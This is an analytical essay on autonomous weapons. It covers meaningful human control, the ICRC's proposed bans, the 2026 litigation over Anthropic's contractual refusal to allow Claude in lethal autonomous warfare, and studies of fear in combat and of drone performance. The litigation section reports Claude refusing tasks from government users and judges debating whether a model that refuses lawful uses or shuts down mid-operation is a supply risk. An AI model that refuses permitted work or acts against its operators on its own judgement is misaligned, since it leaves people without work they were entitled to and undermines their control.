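Many critics of the American approach prefer the phrase "meaningful human control". It sounds stricter, but its supporters have often not said what a person must do to control a weapon that chooses its own targets. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an answer in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from a theory of moral responsibility in which we control our actions if we would have acted differently given a good reason to. They then set two conditions, tracking and tracing, for a machine to be under meaningful human control.

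Tracking means that the weapon responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. For example, an officer who wants to destroy tanks that are still fighting has a reason to hold fire if medics are treating the crew of a wrecked tank. A drone that scores the wreck the same whether or not medics are there does not respond to her reason, so it is not fully under her control even though she launched it. A drone that recognises tanks partly by the mud around them also has a tracking problem, even on a day when it hits only tanks, because it might have attacked a muddy lorry. A good hit rate in one set of circumstances cannot establish tracking, which depends on what the weapon would do if circumstances changed.

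Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the weapon to understand both what it can do and that others can rightly hold them responsible for its effects. An engineer may know how the classifier fails but nothing about the village where the army will use it, while an officer may know the village but treat the classifier's score as fact. Neither meets the condition, because one person must have all the required understanding. Tracing is also a possible answer to Sparrow's responsibility gap, because an army that followed it would have to identify a responsible person before using the weapon, and could not use it if nobody suitable was found.

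On this account, approving each attack is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. The supervisor who has to judge a new target every three seconds approves every attack, but she may not know why the software proposed it. A captain who knows his ship's automatic gun well and switches it on in an empty sea can meet both conditions, even though the gun fires by itself.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account is harder to use as a legal standard. A weapon may respond to some reasons and miss others, and the account doesn't specify how responsive it must be. It can also be unclear whose reasons count. A robot that attacks every adult left in a district after noon responds very well to the reasons of a commander who wants the district empty. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can reply that these are not moral reasons, but the commander would probably disagree. Their conditions help engineers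 decide what a weapon should detect, but a treaty inspector would need a standard that is easier to check.

### The Red Cross design

The ICRC's proposal is easier to check because it starts with two bans on autonomous weapons. One covers weapons whose effects users cannot adequately understand, predict or explain, including those that keep learning after launch. The other covers weapons designed or used to attack people.

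The ICRC would restrict all other autonomous weapons. It would let them attack only things that are military by nature, such as warships and radars, and not a farmhouse that fighters are using for the night. It would limit how long the weapons operate, how large an area they cover and how many attacks they make, and would allow their use only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. A person would also have to supervise them and be able to step in and switch them off.

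Phalanx would pass these tests on the open sea. The tank-hunting drone might pass them in empty desert, but not in the area with two hundred tractors and lorries, no matter how good its classifier is. A sentry gun that fires at anyone who crosses a line would be illegal. Under the American directive, officials could approve all three.

Banning machines from attacking people but not tanks makes sense as a way to reduce mistakes, even though destroying a tank usually kills its crew. The ICRC's main legal reason for the ban is that a machine may miss a surrender or a disabling wound. Tank crews can surrender or be wounded too, but a tank is easier to recognise as a military object than a man in a field is as a fighter. The distinction should be less satisfying to people who object on grounds of dignity, since nobody considers the lives of the crew when a machine attacks a tank either.

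These limits would also have a military disadvantage. Requiring supervision conflicts with one of the best reasons for autonomy, which is that autonomous weapons can keep working when their radio links are jammed. An army could still use terminal guidance against soldiers or vehicles. It would mainly lose weapons that search for targets beyond radio range and unsupervised guns that guard a position against infantry. A state might accept that loss if its enemies did too, which is why the ICRC is asking for a treaty. States have been discussing the matter in Geneva.

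### Anthropic's two refusals

Anthropic, a San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models, tried to limit autonomous weapons through its contracts. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that most of what happened is undisputed.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon has had access to special versions called Claude Gov since March 2025. Anthropic allowed the military to use them for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that it also allowed their use for developing weapons. But Anthropic's terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". For a time the Pentagon accepted this.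 One of its agencies cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn, while discussing a new use of Claude on a Pentagon platform called GenAI.mil, officials told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. A better model might overcome that objection, but Anthropic also said that giving up its limits would contradict its founding values.

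Claude is a language model, unlike the small image classifier in a tank-hunting drone, but it could still run an attack. The later ruling by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) includes a description of Claude classifying an object as a military target, determining that the criteria for an attack are met and launching the weapon. Anthropic was refusing to supply one component, and it could not stop the Pentagon from building autonomous weapons without Claude, as Harpy's makers did decades ago.

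Hegseth's January strategy had required every AI supplier to allow "any lawful use". When he met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply-chain risk", a label for suppliers that could endanger military systems. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that using the Act would have meant treating the company as essential to national security rather than as a threat to it.

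Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. On 4 March Anthropic received formal notice that it was a supply-chain risk. Michael had sent Amodei new draft contract language that morning and written, "I think we are very close here."

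### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge each designation in a different court. It sued in both on 9 March.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, for national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
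| Last of the listed ways to interfere with a system's design | "otherwise subvert" | "otherwise manipulate" |
| Judges | Lin, sitting alone | Katsas and Rao for the Pentagon, Henderson against |
| Main ruling | 27 August, for Anthropic | 25 September, for the Pentagon |

On 26 March Lin, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, suspended the first designation and the wider bans until she could rule on the whole case. In her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, she described a public debate over whether Anthropic or the Pentagon should decide what Claude is safe enough to do, but she ruled on narrower legal grounds. According to Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures*, she found that Anthropic would probably succeed in showing that officials had retaliated against it for its speech, denied it a fair process and broken administrative law.

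The court in Washington refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the Pentagon's supply of AI during the war against Iran, and did not consider who was right.

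In August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The Pentagon had justified the designation with a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude mid-operation. By August nobody disputed that once the Pentagon has installed Claude, Anthropic cannot see what soldiers type, change the model or shut it down. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect, and argued instead that it could not trust a company that had become hostile in the press. Lin concluded that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising them. She also found that a supplier that openly insists on contract terms does not fit the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. But she emphasised that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

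A month later the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one, in an opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. In their view, Anthropic "manipulates" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and the law does not require a bad motive. The test is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They accepted that the company's intentions might be noble. They rejected its free-speech claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded it for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions about AI. They also found that officials had given it a fair chance to object after the designation.

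Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence that Anthropic was a bad actor, according to Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*.

The two rulings can both be correct, because one law concerns adversaries and the other concerns anyone. But the judges also drew different conclusions from the same events. The majority in Washington noted that Claude had refused tasks from government users more than once. Lin discussed one such case at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic fixed the problem, and she found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied. The majority also relied on a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation, which press reports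 identified as the capture of Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January. Lin found that an Anthropic executive had raised a question about the operation with a contractor, but that Amodei had then told the Pentagon the company had no objection.

The majority's reading of "manipulate" would cover most AI companies, since they routinely train their models to refuse some requests. The law also requires the secretary to find that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the court thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates, even after the government had dropped its claim about tampering with installed versions. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying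 on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could apply to every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026) thinks it probably will, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now, the September ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work.

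### Whether a supplier should have a say

The Pentagon's best argument is that soldiers need to know before an operation whether their tools will work. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) to the uncertainty of letting an essential supplier keep control over lawful military uses. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down and make an important operation fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Michael claimed that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its prohibitions only if officials called the company in real time. The ship's officer with six missiles arriving in 50 seconds would have no time to call. Voters can also remove a government that fights badly, which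 they cannot do with Amodei.

Anthropic's best argument is that the company that builds a model knows where it fails, and may refuse to sell it for a job the model cannot do safely. Refusing in advance is also different from sabotage. The two prohibitions on Claude Gov were only contract terms, and Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them. Its lawyer told the judges in Washington that the Pentagon could choose not to buy Claude if it did not meet the Pentagon's needs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

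The Pentagon's argument is a good reason to buy from someone else but a weaker reason to call Anthropic a security risk, especially as officials were still negotiating with the company on the day it received the letters. Michael's point about calling the company is also weaker than it seems, because without an exception the contract would have prohibited the use altogether. The weakness in Anthropic's position is that if every supplier of essential software added its own prohibitions, commanders would have to plan around differing private rules that could change with each contract.

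The Pentagon and Anthropic may have disagreed little about what Claude should do in practice. The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either prohibited purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If Amodei is right about reliability, a weapon run by Claude should also fail the tests in Directive 3000.09. But one of the three officials who would review such a weapon before development is Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who spent the winter trying to get the prohibition removed. Neither court decided whether Claude is reliable enough to run a weapon.

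### What other companies accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised these concerns. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The part of the contract that OpenAI published allows use of its models for all lawful purposes and bars them from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

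This clause depends on what the policy requires. Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgement but allows attacks that no person has approved, so the clause adds little to the limits the Pentagon has already set. If Hegseth relaxed the directive, he would also loosen the contract's limits.

OpenAI relies more on technical limits. It keeps its own safety software running and supplies its models only through the cloud, which it argues makes them unsuitable for fully autonomous weapons. This is plausible for a drone that has lost its radio link and so cannot reach the model, but a model in a data centre could still choose targets for weapons that remain connected. Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in a staff memo that the press obtained, though OpenAI had just won the business his company was losing.

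Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and so did a group of retired senior officers and former heads of the armed services. But as long as another company will sign, one company's refusal mostly determines who gets the contract. A statutory limit would bind the Pentagon and all its suppliers equally and give commanders one rule to plan around. In its recent defence laws, Congress has asked only for an annual report, until the end of 2029, on the autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys, and for notice whenever the Pentagon waives a review.

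## What fear and pain do to human soldiers

Fear worsens people's aim and judgement, and almost anyone breaks down after long enough in combat. But the argument that machines fight better because they feel no fear or pain assumes that these only make soldiers fight worse. People who cannot feel fear or pain tend to get hurt, and the best-known statistic about soldiers who failed to fight was probably a guess.

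### The riflemen who did not fire

Samuel Marshall, a journalist who worked as a US Army historian during the Second World War, became known for *Men Against Fire* (1947). According to American Heritage, he claimed that no more than a fifth of the men in any American infantry unit, and generally as few as 15 per cent, had ever fired at the enemy. Arkin repeats the figure in his case for robots. If it were right, 100 riflemen would have had the firepower of about 15, and even a mediocre machine that always fired would be a great improvement.

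Spiller (1988) challenged the data behind this claim in *S. L. A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire*. History News Network quotes his conclusion that the systematic collection of data "appears to have been an invention". Marshall said he had interviewed hundreds of companies, but Spiller worked out that he would not have had time. Marshall's wartime assistant did not remember him asking soldiers whether they had fired. HistoryNet reports that Marshall's surviving notes contain no record of the question either.

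For *S. L. A. Marshall's Men Against Fire* (2003), Chambers interviewed Frank Brennan, who escorted Marshall to the front in Korea as a lieutenant in 1953. Brennan remembered Marshall sitting in a bunker with about half a dozen exhausted men for an hour or two and making a few notes. Brennan thought this worked well for reconstructing a battle, but the number of men who had fired came up only incidentally. Chambers concludes that Marshall's famous figure for the share of men who fired was probably a guess.

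Even an accurate count of who fired would not have shown that the others were afraid. Marshall blamed an inner resistance to killing. *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire* (Engen, 2011) lists other reasons a soldier might not fire, such as having no target or orders to wait. Marshall also saw each company after only one action, so he could not tell whether the same men held back every time.

In Engen's Canadian records, officers complained instead that nervous troops fired too early and too much, which wasted ammunition and gave away their positions. British and Canadian weapons specialists studied more than 100 rifle companies in north-west Europe in 1944 and 1945 and do not seem to have noticed widespread failure to fire. In an American survey from the same war, soldiers said that shooting before seeing a target was a far more common mistake among new replacements than freezing. Marshall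 saw frightened troops do this on Makin Island in 1943 but left it out of his reports because he already believed the real problem was too little firing.

Soldiers were mostly willing to shoot, contrary to what Marshall's figure suggests, but frightened beginners often shot at nothing. On this evidence, a machine's advantage would be that it could wait for a target, though a soldier with enough training and experience could do so too.

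### Police officers under fire

Researchers cannot ethically put soldiers in mortal danger to see how well they shoot, so some of the best experiments use police officers and plastic pellets. In *Shoot or don't shoot?* (2012), the Dutch psychologist Arne Nieuwenhuys and his colleagues tested 36 officers with an average of almost 15 years' service. The officers watched videos in which suspects suddenly appeared and either fired a gun or surrendered unarmed. Each officer took the test twice, once with a cannon that could fire pellets back and once with the cannon off. Li and Cui's review of eye-tracking research, *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force* (2026), includes the experiment.

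The cannon made the officers more anxious. They shot less accurately and fired more often at suspects who were surrendering. Their eye movements did not seem to change, so the extra mistakes probably didn't come from looking in the wrong place. Nieuwenhuys and his colleagues concluded that anxious officers relied more on what they expected to see.

In another of the group's experiments, *Effects of threat on police officers' shooting behavior* (2012), officers facing an approaching suspect fired earlier when the threat was high, although their judgements of the suspect's distance stayed the same. Other researchers have found less consistent effects. *Factors Influencing Marksmanship in Police Officers* covers six studies of high-threat exercises. Anxiety rose in all six, but shooting got worse in only some of them.

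Firing early is not always a mistake. A study of police cadets, also called *Shoot or Don't Shoot?*, describes an experiment in which suspects held a gun pointing at the ground. Suspects took 360 milliseconds on average to raise the gun and shoot, while officers who already had their guns aimed took 380 milliseconds to respond. An officer who waits for the gun to move will therefore usually fire second. If fear makes him fire before he sees it move, he will shoot more gunmen in time, but also more people who were surrendering.

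A robot with nobody to protect could wait those 360 milliseconds, as it could at a checkpoint, and so could an officer controlling it from another room. The experiments are therefore better evidence for keeping people out of danger than for taking the decision away from them.

Real danger may also affect people differently than pellets do. The cadet study cites research on Norwegian officers who tended to hold their fire in real confrontations until they were attacked. They may have feared killing the wrong person more than being shot, and a pellet cannon cannot reproduce the first fear.

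### Memory, exhaustion and breakdown

Soldiers who have just been in a fight may be poor witnesses to what they saw. In 2004 the American psychiatrist Charles Morgan and his colleagues reported on about 500 service members at survival schools, which teach people how to behave in captivity and can frighten them more than most laboratories can. After about 12 hours in a mock prison camp, each trainee went through two interrogations of about 40 minutes, a mild one and one in which the interrogator physically confronted them. Among those who tried to pick an interrogator out of a live line-up a day later, about 62 per cent recognised the mild interrogator, but only about 30 per cent recognised the one who had physically confronted them. The violence of a fight doesn't change what a robot's camera records unless it destroys the camera.

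Exhaustion does similar damage even when soldiers feel much less fear. Harris Lieberman, a US Army psychologist, and his colleagues tested 31 officers from an elite unit during a 53-hour exercise in the heat in which they slept about three hours. Their reactions, attention, memory and reasoning got much worse. The researchers judged the decline greater than drunkenness usually causes. The officers were not under attack, so their results mostly show the effects of too little sleep, food and water.

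In real combat, soldiers can face both fear and exhaustion for weeks. The doctors Roy Swank and Walter Marchand wrote in 1946 that 98 per cent of the troops who survived 60 days of continuous combat became psychiatric casualties. Duane Schultz, a writer on military history, connects this figure with fierce and sustained fighting such as that in Normandy, though writers on military robots often quote it as a general limit on human endurance. Army psychologists saw the effectiveness of soldiers in Normandy fall sharply after 30 days and described them as nearly vegetative after 45, according to the National WWII Museum's *WWII Post-Traumatic Stress*.

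The 98 per cent figure also covers only survivors. Suppose a company of 200 has lost 150 men to death, wounds and illness by day 60. If 49 of the remaining 50 have broken down, they make up 98 per cent of the survivors but about a quarter of the original company. Units relieved every two weeks would not reach 60 days of continuous combat.

Rest helped a great deal. Frederick Hanson, an army psychiatrist, treated hundreds of soldiers after the American defeat at Kasserine Pass in 1943 and found that many had mainly gone too long without sleep, HistoryNet reports. The First Armored Division gave such men complete rest, hot meals and a bath near the front, and between 50 and 70 per cent returned to combat within three days, according to PBS. (Returning to combat does not mean that they had recovered.)

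An army would still need somewhat fewer machines than soldiers. If a third of its soldiers must be resting at any time, it needs 150 to keep 100 at the front. Machines need repairs and charging instead, so the difference depends on how often they break down.

Pain may matter less than supporters of robots assume. The American anaesthetist Henry Beecher questioned more than 200 badly wounded soldiers at forward hospitals in the Second World War, and only about a quarter said they were in enough pain to want something for it. Beecher thought a wound might come as a relief because it meant leaving the battle. His patients had already stopped fighting, so he could not tell how many had stopped because of pain. But if most of them felt so little pain, many had probably stopped because of blood loss or a broken bone, and damage of that kind can stop a machine too.

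### Why soldiers mistreat civilians

In 2006 the US Army asked troops in Iraq about their treatment of civilians for the first time. About 10 per cent of the 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines surveyed reported mistreating noncombatants, which meant damaging property or hitting or kicking someone unnecessarily. Harben (2007), in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*, adds that troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report this as those with low levels. Mistreatment was similarly associated with heavy combat and signs of a mental health problem and, according to Arkin's summary of the survey, with the loss of a team member.

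*Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) gives slightly higher figures for the soldiers alone. In its table, 13 per cent had damaged property unnecessarily, 6 per cent had hit or kicked a noncombatant and 37 per cent had insulted or cursed one.

Warner and colleagues also looked for what predicted mistreatment of civilians in a brigade of about 3,500 soldiers. Combat exposure was the strongest predictor. Each extra point on a 45-point scale multiplied the odds of mistreating a civilian by about 1.07, so ten extra points roughly doubled them. Soldiers with symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder had no higher odds than others after adjusting for combat exposure. But only 28 of the 421 soldiers in this part of the study admitted mistreatment, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link between these symptoms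 and mistreatment.

The association with combat does not show that fear was responsible. Soldiers who saw more combat had more reason to be afraid, but they had also lost more friends and spent more time among civilians. An older study of Vietnam veterans has the same problem. As Arkin reports it, all the men from heavy combat had seen atrocities or had taken part in or helped with the murder of noncombatants, compared with a third of those from moderate combat and 8 per cent from light combat. These figures include men who only witnessed atrocities, so they do not show how much more likely the men in heavy combat were to kill noncombatants.

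Reported misconduct also fell after the brigade's leaders discussed it with their own soldiers in sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, using clips from films such as *Platoon*. Before this training, 13.6 per cent of 397 soldiers surveyed reported damaging property unnecessarily. Afterwards, 5.0 per cent of a new sample of 421 did. Reports of hitting or kicking fell from 6.1 to 3.3 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a civilian rose from 36 to 59 per cent.

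Warner and colleagues could not assign soldiers to the training at random, and some soldiers may have learned what they ought to answer. More time in Iraq is unlikely to explain the improvement, because soldiers in the wider survey who had been there longer behaved worse. Because the training took less than two hours, the result supports Sharkey's view that a robot should have to outperform a well-trained soldier.

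### How many atrocities come from fear

Nobody seems to have counted how many atrocities come from fear. Arkin lists eleven explanations for war crimes by combat troops, and fear is not among them. The closest is the stress on units that are short of soldiers. Several involve other emotions, such as a desire for revenge after heavy losses, overpowering frustration and pleasure in killing. Others involve the organisation, including weak leadership, unclear orders and pressure to produce a high body count.

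A machine would not feel anger either, and Arkin's argument is stronger for anger than for fear. But a person still decides what the machine may attack, and that person can be angry. A commander who has just lost three soldiers can lower the confidence threshold for attacking a target, and all his machines will then kill on weaker evidence.

Replacing soldiers with machines would do even less to prevent abuses that stem from orders and policy. In April 2006 marines in Hamdania, Iraq, took Hashim Awad, a disabled man of 54, from his home and shot him by the road. They placed a rifle and a shovel beside him, according to the ACLU's *Naval Criminal Investigative Demand (NCIS) Documents*. Panic does not explain why they took him from his home or planted a rifle. Human Rights First blamed the attitudes recorded in the 2006 survey on senior civilians who had told commanders to "take the gloves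 off".

Fear may account for more of the deaths that are never listed as war crimes. A soldier who shoots a driver after honestly mistaking him for a bomber has usually committed no crime, and a survey about kicking people and breaking their property would not record the shooting. The Dutch police experiment suggests that people make such mistakes more often when they feel threatened. A machine without fear could prevent some of these mistakes if it recognised people at least as well as a soldier does.

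### What fear and pain are for

A few people are born unable to feel pain. In 2006 the British geneticist James Cox and his colleagues described six such children from three families in northern Pakistan. The children could feel touch, warmth and pressure, and their intelligence appeared normal. All six had injured their lips or tongues by biting them, and two had lost the front third of the tongue. Most had broken bones or developed bone infections. The first case the researchers heard of was a boy who put knives through his arms and walked on burning coals as a street performer. He died before his fourteenth birthday after jumping off a roof.

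Pain makes a person protect an injury before it gets worse. Children born unable to feel pain can learn that a broken leg needs rest, but nothing forces them to stop walking on it. A soldier who limps away from a fight on a cracked ankle is useless that afternoon but may be back in six weeks, whereas he may never be fit again if he runs on it.

Fear helps people avoid dangers that have not yet hurt them. An American woman whom researchers call SM lost both amygdalae, the parts of the brain most closely associated with fear, to a rare disease. In 2011 the neuropsychologist Justin Feinstein and his colleagues described taking her to an exotic pet shop. She had always said that she hated snakes, but she held one and asked 15 times whether she could touch the larger, more dangerous ones. Criminals had threatened her with a knife and with a gun, and she kept walking through the park where a man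 had held a knife to her throat.

SM understood danger and could describe it, but she still did not avoid it. She is only one patient, and she lived in a dangerous area, so some of the threats she faced were probably bad luck. She could also still feel some kinds of fear, and she panicked when the same researchers later had her breathe air rich in carbon dioxide.

Soldiers need some of this alarm too. *A Reasonable Officer*, a study of police in a realistic lethal-force exercise, cites research in which both too little and too much arousal lead to mistakes. A sentry who feels nothing at a noise in the dark may not look. Fear makes soldiers dig deeper trenches and stay in them, and makes a patrol turn back when it meets a stronger enemy. It also makes surrounded troops surrender, which saves lives on both sides. A garrison of machines might fight until the attackers destroyed every one. Its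 commander might welcome that, but it would prolong a battle whose result was already clear.

Fear sometimes encourages the wrong response. Nieuwenhuys, Weber and colleagues (2017), in *Sitting duck or scaredy-cat*, compared officers who stepped aside before shooting with officers who shot first. The officers preferred to step first, and when they did, they were less anxious and shot more accurately, but were more likely to get hit. Fear can also spread through a unit and turn an orderly retreat into a rout, in which soldiers abandon their weapons and positions they could have held.

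### What a machine needs instead

A machine needs substitutes for what fear and pain do. The simplest to build is damage sensing. A robot can measure the temperature of its motors, the current they draw and how far each joint moves. If the software commands a leg to swing 30 degrees and it swings 20, something is wrong. But unless the designers connect these readings to the robot's behaviour, the robot will be like SM, with correct information about a danger but no tendency to avoid it. A broken sensor may also give normal readings when the robot is damaged.

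The machine also needs to estimate dangers that have not yet damaged it. Small differences in risk compound quickly. A robot with a 5 per cent chance of destruction each minute has a 36 per cent chance of lasting 20 minutes (0.95²⁰). At 10 per cent a minute, its chance falls to 12 per cent. Designers can base these estimates on earlier fights, but the enemy will change its methods. An experienced soldier may feel uneasy when no children are in a street where they usually play. A robot will ignore their absence unless its designers programmed it to notice or its training data contain similar cases.

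Finally, the machine needs a rule for when to abandon a task. Suppose a $20,000 robot is carrying ammunition worth $30,000 to the unit waiting for it. If the robot continues, it has a 60 per cent chance of delivering the load and returning, and a 40 per cent chance of being destroyed by the enemy on the way. If it turns back, it has a 90 per cent chance of returning. Continuing is worth 0.6 × $30,000 − 0.4 × $20,000, or $10,000 on average. Turning back costs 0.1 × $20,000, or $2,000 on average, so the robot should continue.

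A shell fragment then damages a wheel. The robot now has a 20 per cent chance of completing the delivery and a 70 per cent chance of getting home. Continuing would lose $10,000 on average and turning back $6,000, so it should turn back. If the unit is about to run out of ammunition and the delivery is worth $100,000, continuing would gain $4,000 on average, so the robot should go on. The rule is easy to write, but it is hard to get the probabilities right while the robot is under fire.

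Fear makes a soldier more likely to retreat, but also more likely to shoot at someone who is surrendering. Designers can separate these effects in a robot, so that a higher estimate of danger changes its decision to withdraw without changing its rule for when to fire. This is probably the best argument for replacing fear with software. It holds only if the army is willing to lose the robot, because shooting first can help a robot survive.

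### What would settle the question

Researchers could extend the Dutch police experiment to find out how much fear matters. Soldiers would watch the same videos in three conditions: with the cannon firing at them, with it firing at a robot they control from another room, and with it off. Software would judge the same videos on its own. If the soldiers wrongly shot fewer people when only the robot was in danger, fear for themselves would be part of the problem, and remote control would help solve it. To support the case for an autonomous weapon, the software would have to do better than the soldiers in the other room, including on videos unlike those in its training, because real enemies and civilians will not behave like the actors.

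Armies could test the military side of the argument in exercises with laser weapons. They could send uncrewed vehicles on the same missions with and without a rule for breaking off, and compare how many missions each group completed and how many vehicles it lost. Exercises lasting several days, with some crews well rested and others not, would help separate the effects of fear from those of fatigue.

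Atrocities are harder to study because nobody can stage them as experiments. Historians could take several hundred investigated killings of civilians and have two people independently classify each as mainly due to fear, anger, orders or policy. That would give a first estimate of the share that might have been prevented by using machines without emotions. The estimate would probably be too high, because governments seldom investigate killings they ordered.

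## How uncrewed and autonomous weapons have performed in combat

In nearly every case where machines are known to have succeeded in combat, a person chose the target. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, claims that drones now carry out more than 95 per cent of battlefield strikes (Thomas, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, 2026). Pilots steer most of these drones by camera, so their record is good evidence about uncrewed weapons but much weaker evidence about autonomous ones. Most of the figures also come from armies, ministries and manufacturers, which have more reason to publish successes than failures.

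### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon attacked people comes from Libya. In March 2020, forces of the UN-backed government broke out of Tripoli and drove back the troops of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya reported in its *Letter dated 8 March 2021* that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's convoys and retreating soldiers. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives on its target and explodes. The panel added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

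Because of the word "or", the passage does not identify which weapon made any particular attack. The programming also shows only what the weapons could do, since an operator may still have had a working link that day. Rešlová's ICRC case study, *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reprints an article from The Verge in which experts disagree about the passage. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, thought it "heavily implies" that machine-learning software chose targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London was more doubtful, noting that howitzers and long-range missiles were used in the same fight. According to the article, Haftar's forces suffered "significant casualties", but the panel used those words to describe his Pantsir air-defence systems.

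The manufacturer, STM, had advertised learning algorithms that work against vehicles and people. After the UN report, the company denied that the Kargu-2 could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021). The attack may have been autonomous, but nobody has proved that it was.

The panel was clearer that the new weapons worked. Haftar's units were neither trained nor motivated to resist them and usually retreated in disarray. But the panel credited a combination of armed drones, guided rockets, artillery and jamming, so how much the Kargu-2 contributed is unclear from its account. The weapons probably succeeded partly because the people under attack were afraid.

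### Terminal guidance against jamming

Ukraine has much more experience with terminal guidance. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officers and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Its report, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, puts the success rate of manually flown attack drones at about 10 to 20 per cent, and that of drones with autonomous navigation at about 70 to 80 per cent.

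With VGI-9, one of the most widely used systems, the pilot flies the drone towards the front while the screen shows how badly jamming affects the signal. If the signal fails on the way, a cruise control holds the drone's height, speed and direction until the drone has passed the jammer. The pilot then finds a target on the video and locks on to it, and the software flies the drone into the target without further commands. If the link still works, the pilot can make small corrections, such as steering towards a tank's thinner armour.

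CSIS gives several reasons why pilots miss. A portable Russian jammer protects the area within 200 to 300 metres of a valuable target, and Ukrainian jammers sometimes disrupt Ukrainian drones too. Hills and buildings block the radio signal as the drone descends. Video and commands can take two or three seconds to arrive, while a lorry travelling at 54 kilometres an hour moves 30 to 45 metres. Pilots also make mistakes under stress, which comes partly from knowing that the enemy may find and attack them. Software that takes over for the last few hundred metres removes all of these problems at once, so it is impossible to tell from the higher success rate how much the pilot's fear mattered.

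Guided drones cost much less per hit. At a 15 per cent success rate, nine drones have a 77 per cent chance of hitting at least once (1 − 0.85⁹), about the same as one guided drone with a 75 per cent success rate. This fits CSIS's finding that guided drones often need one or two attempts per target instead of eight or nine. At $500 per drone, the nine cost $4,500. One drone with a guidance module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, which sells for $50 to $100, would cost about $600.

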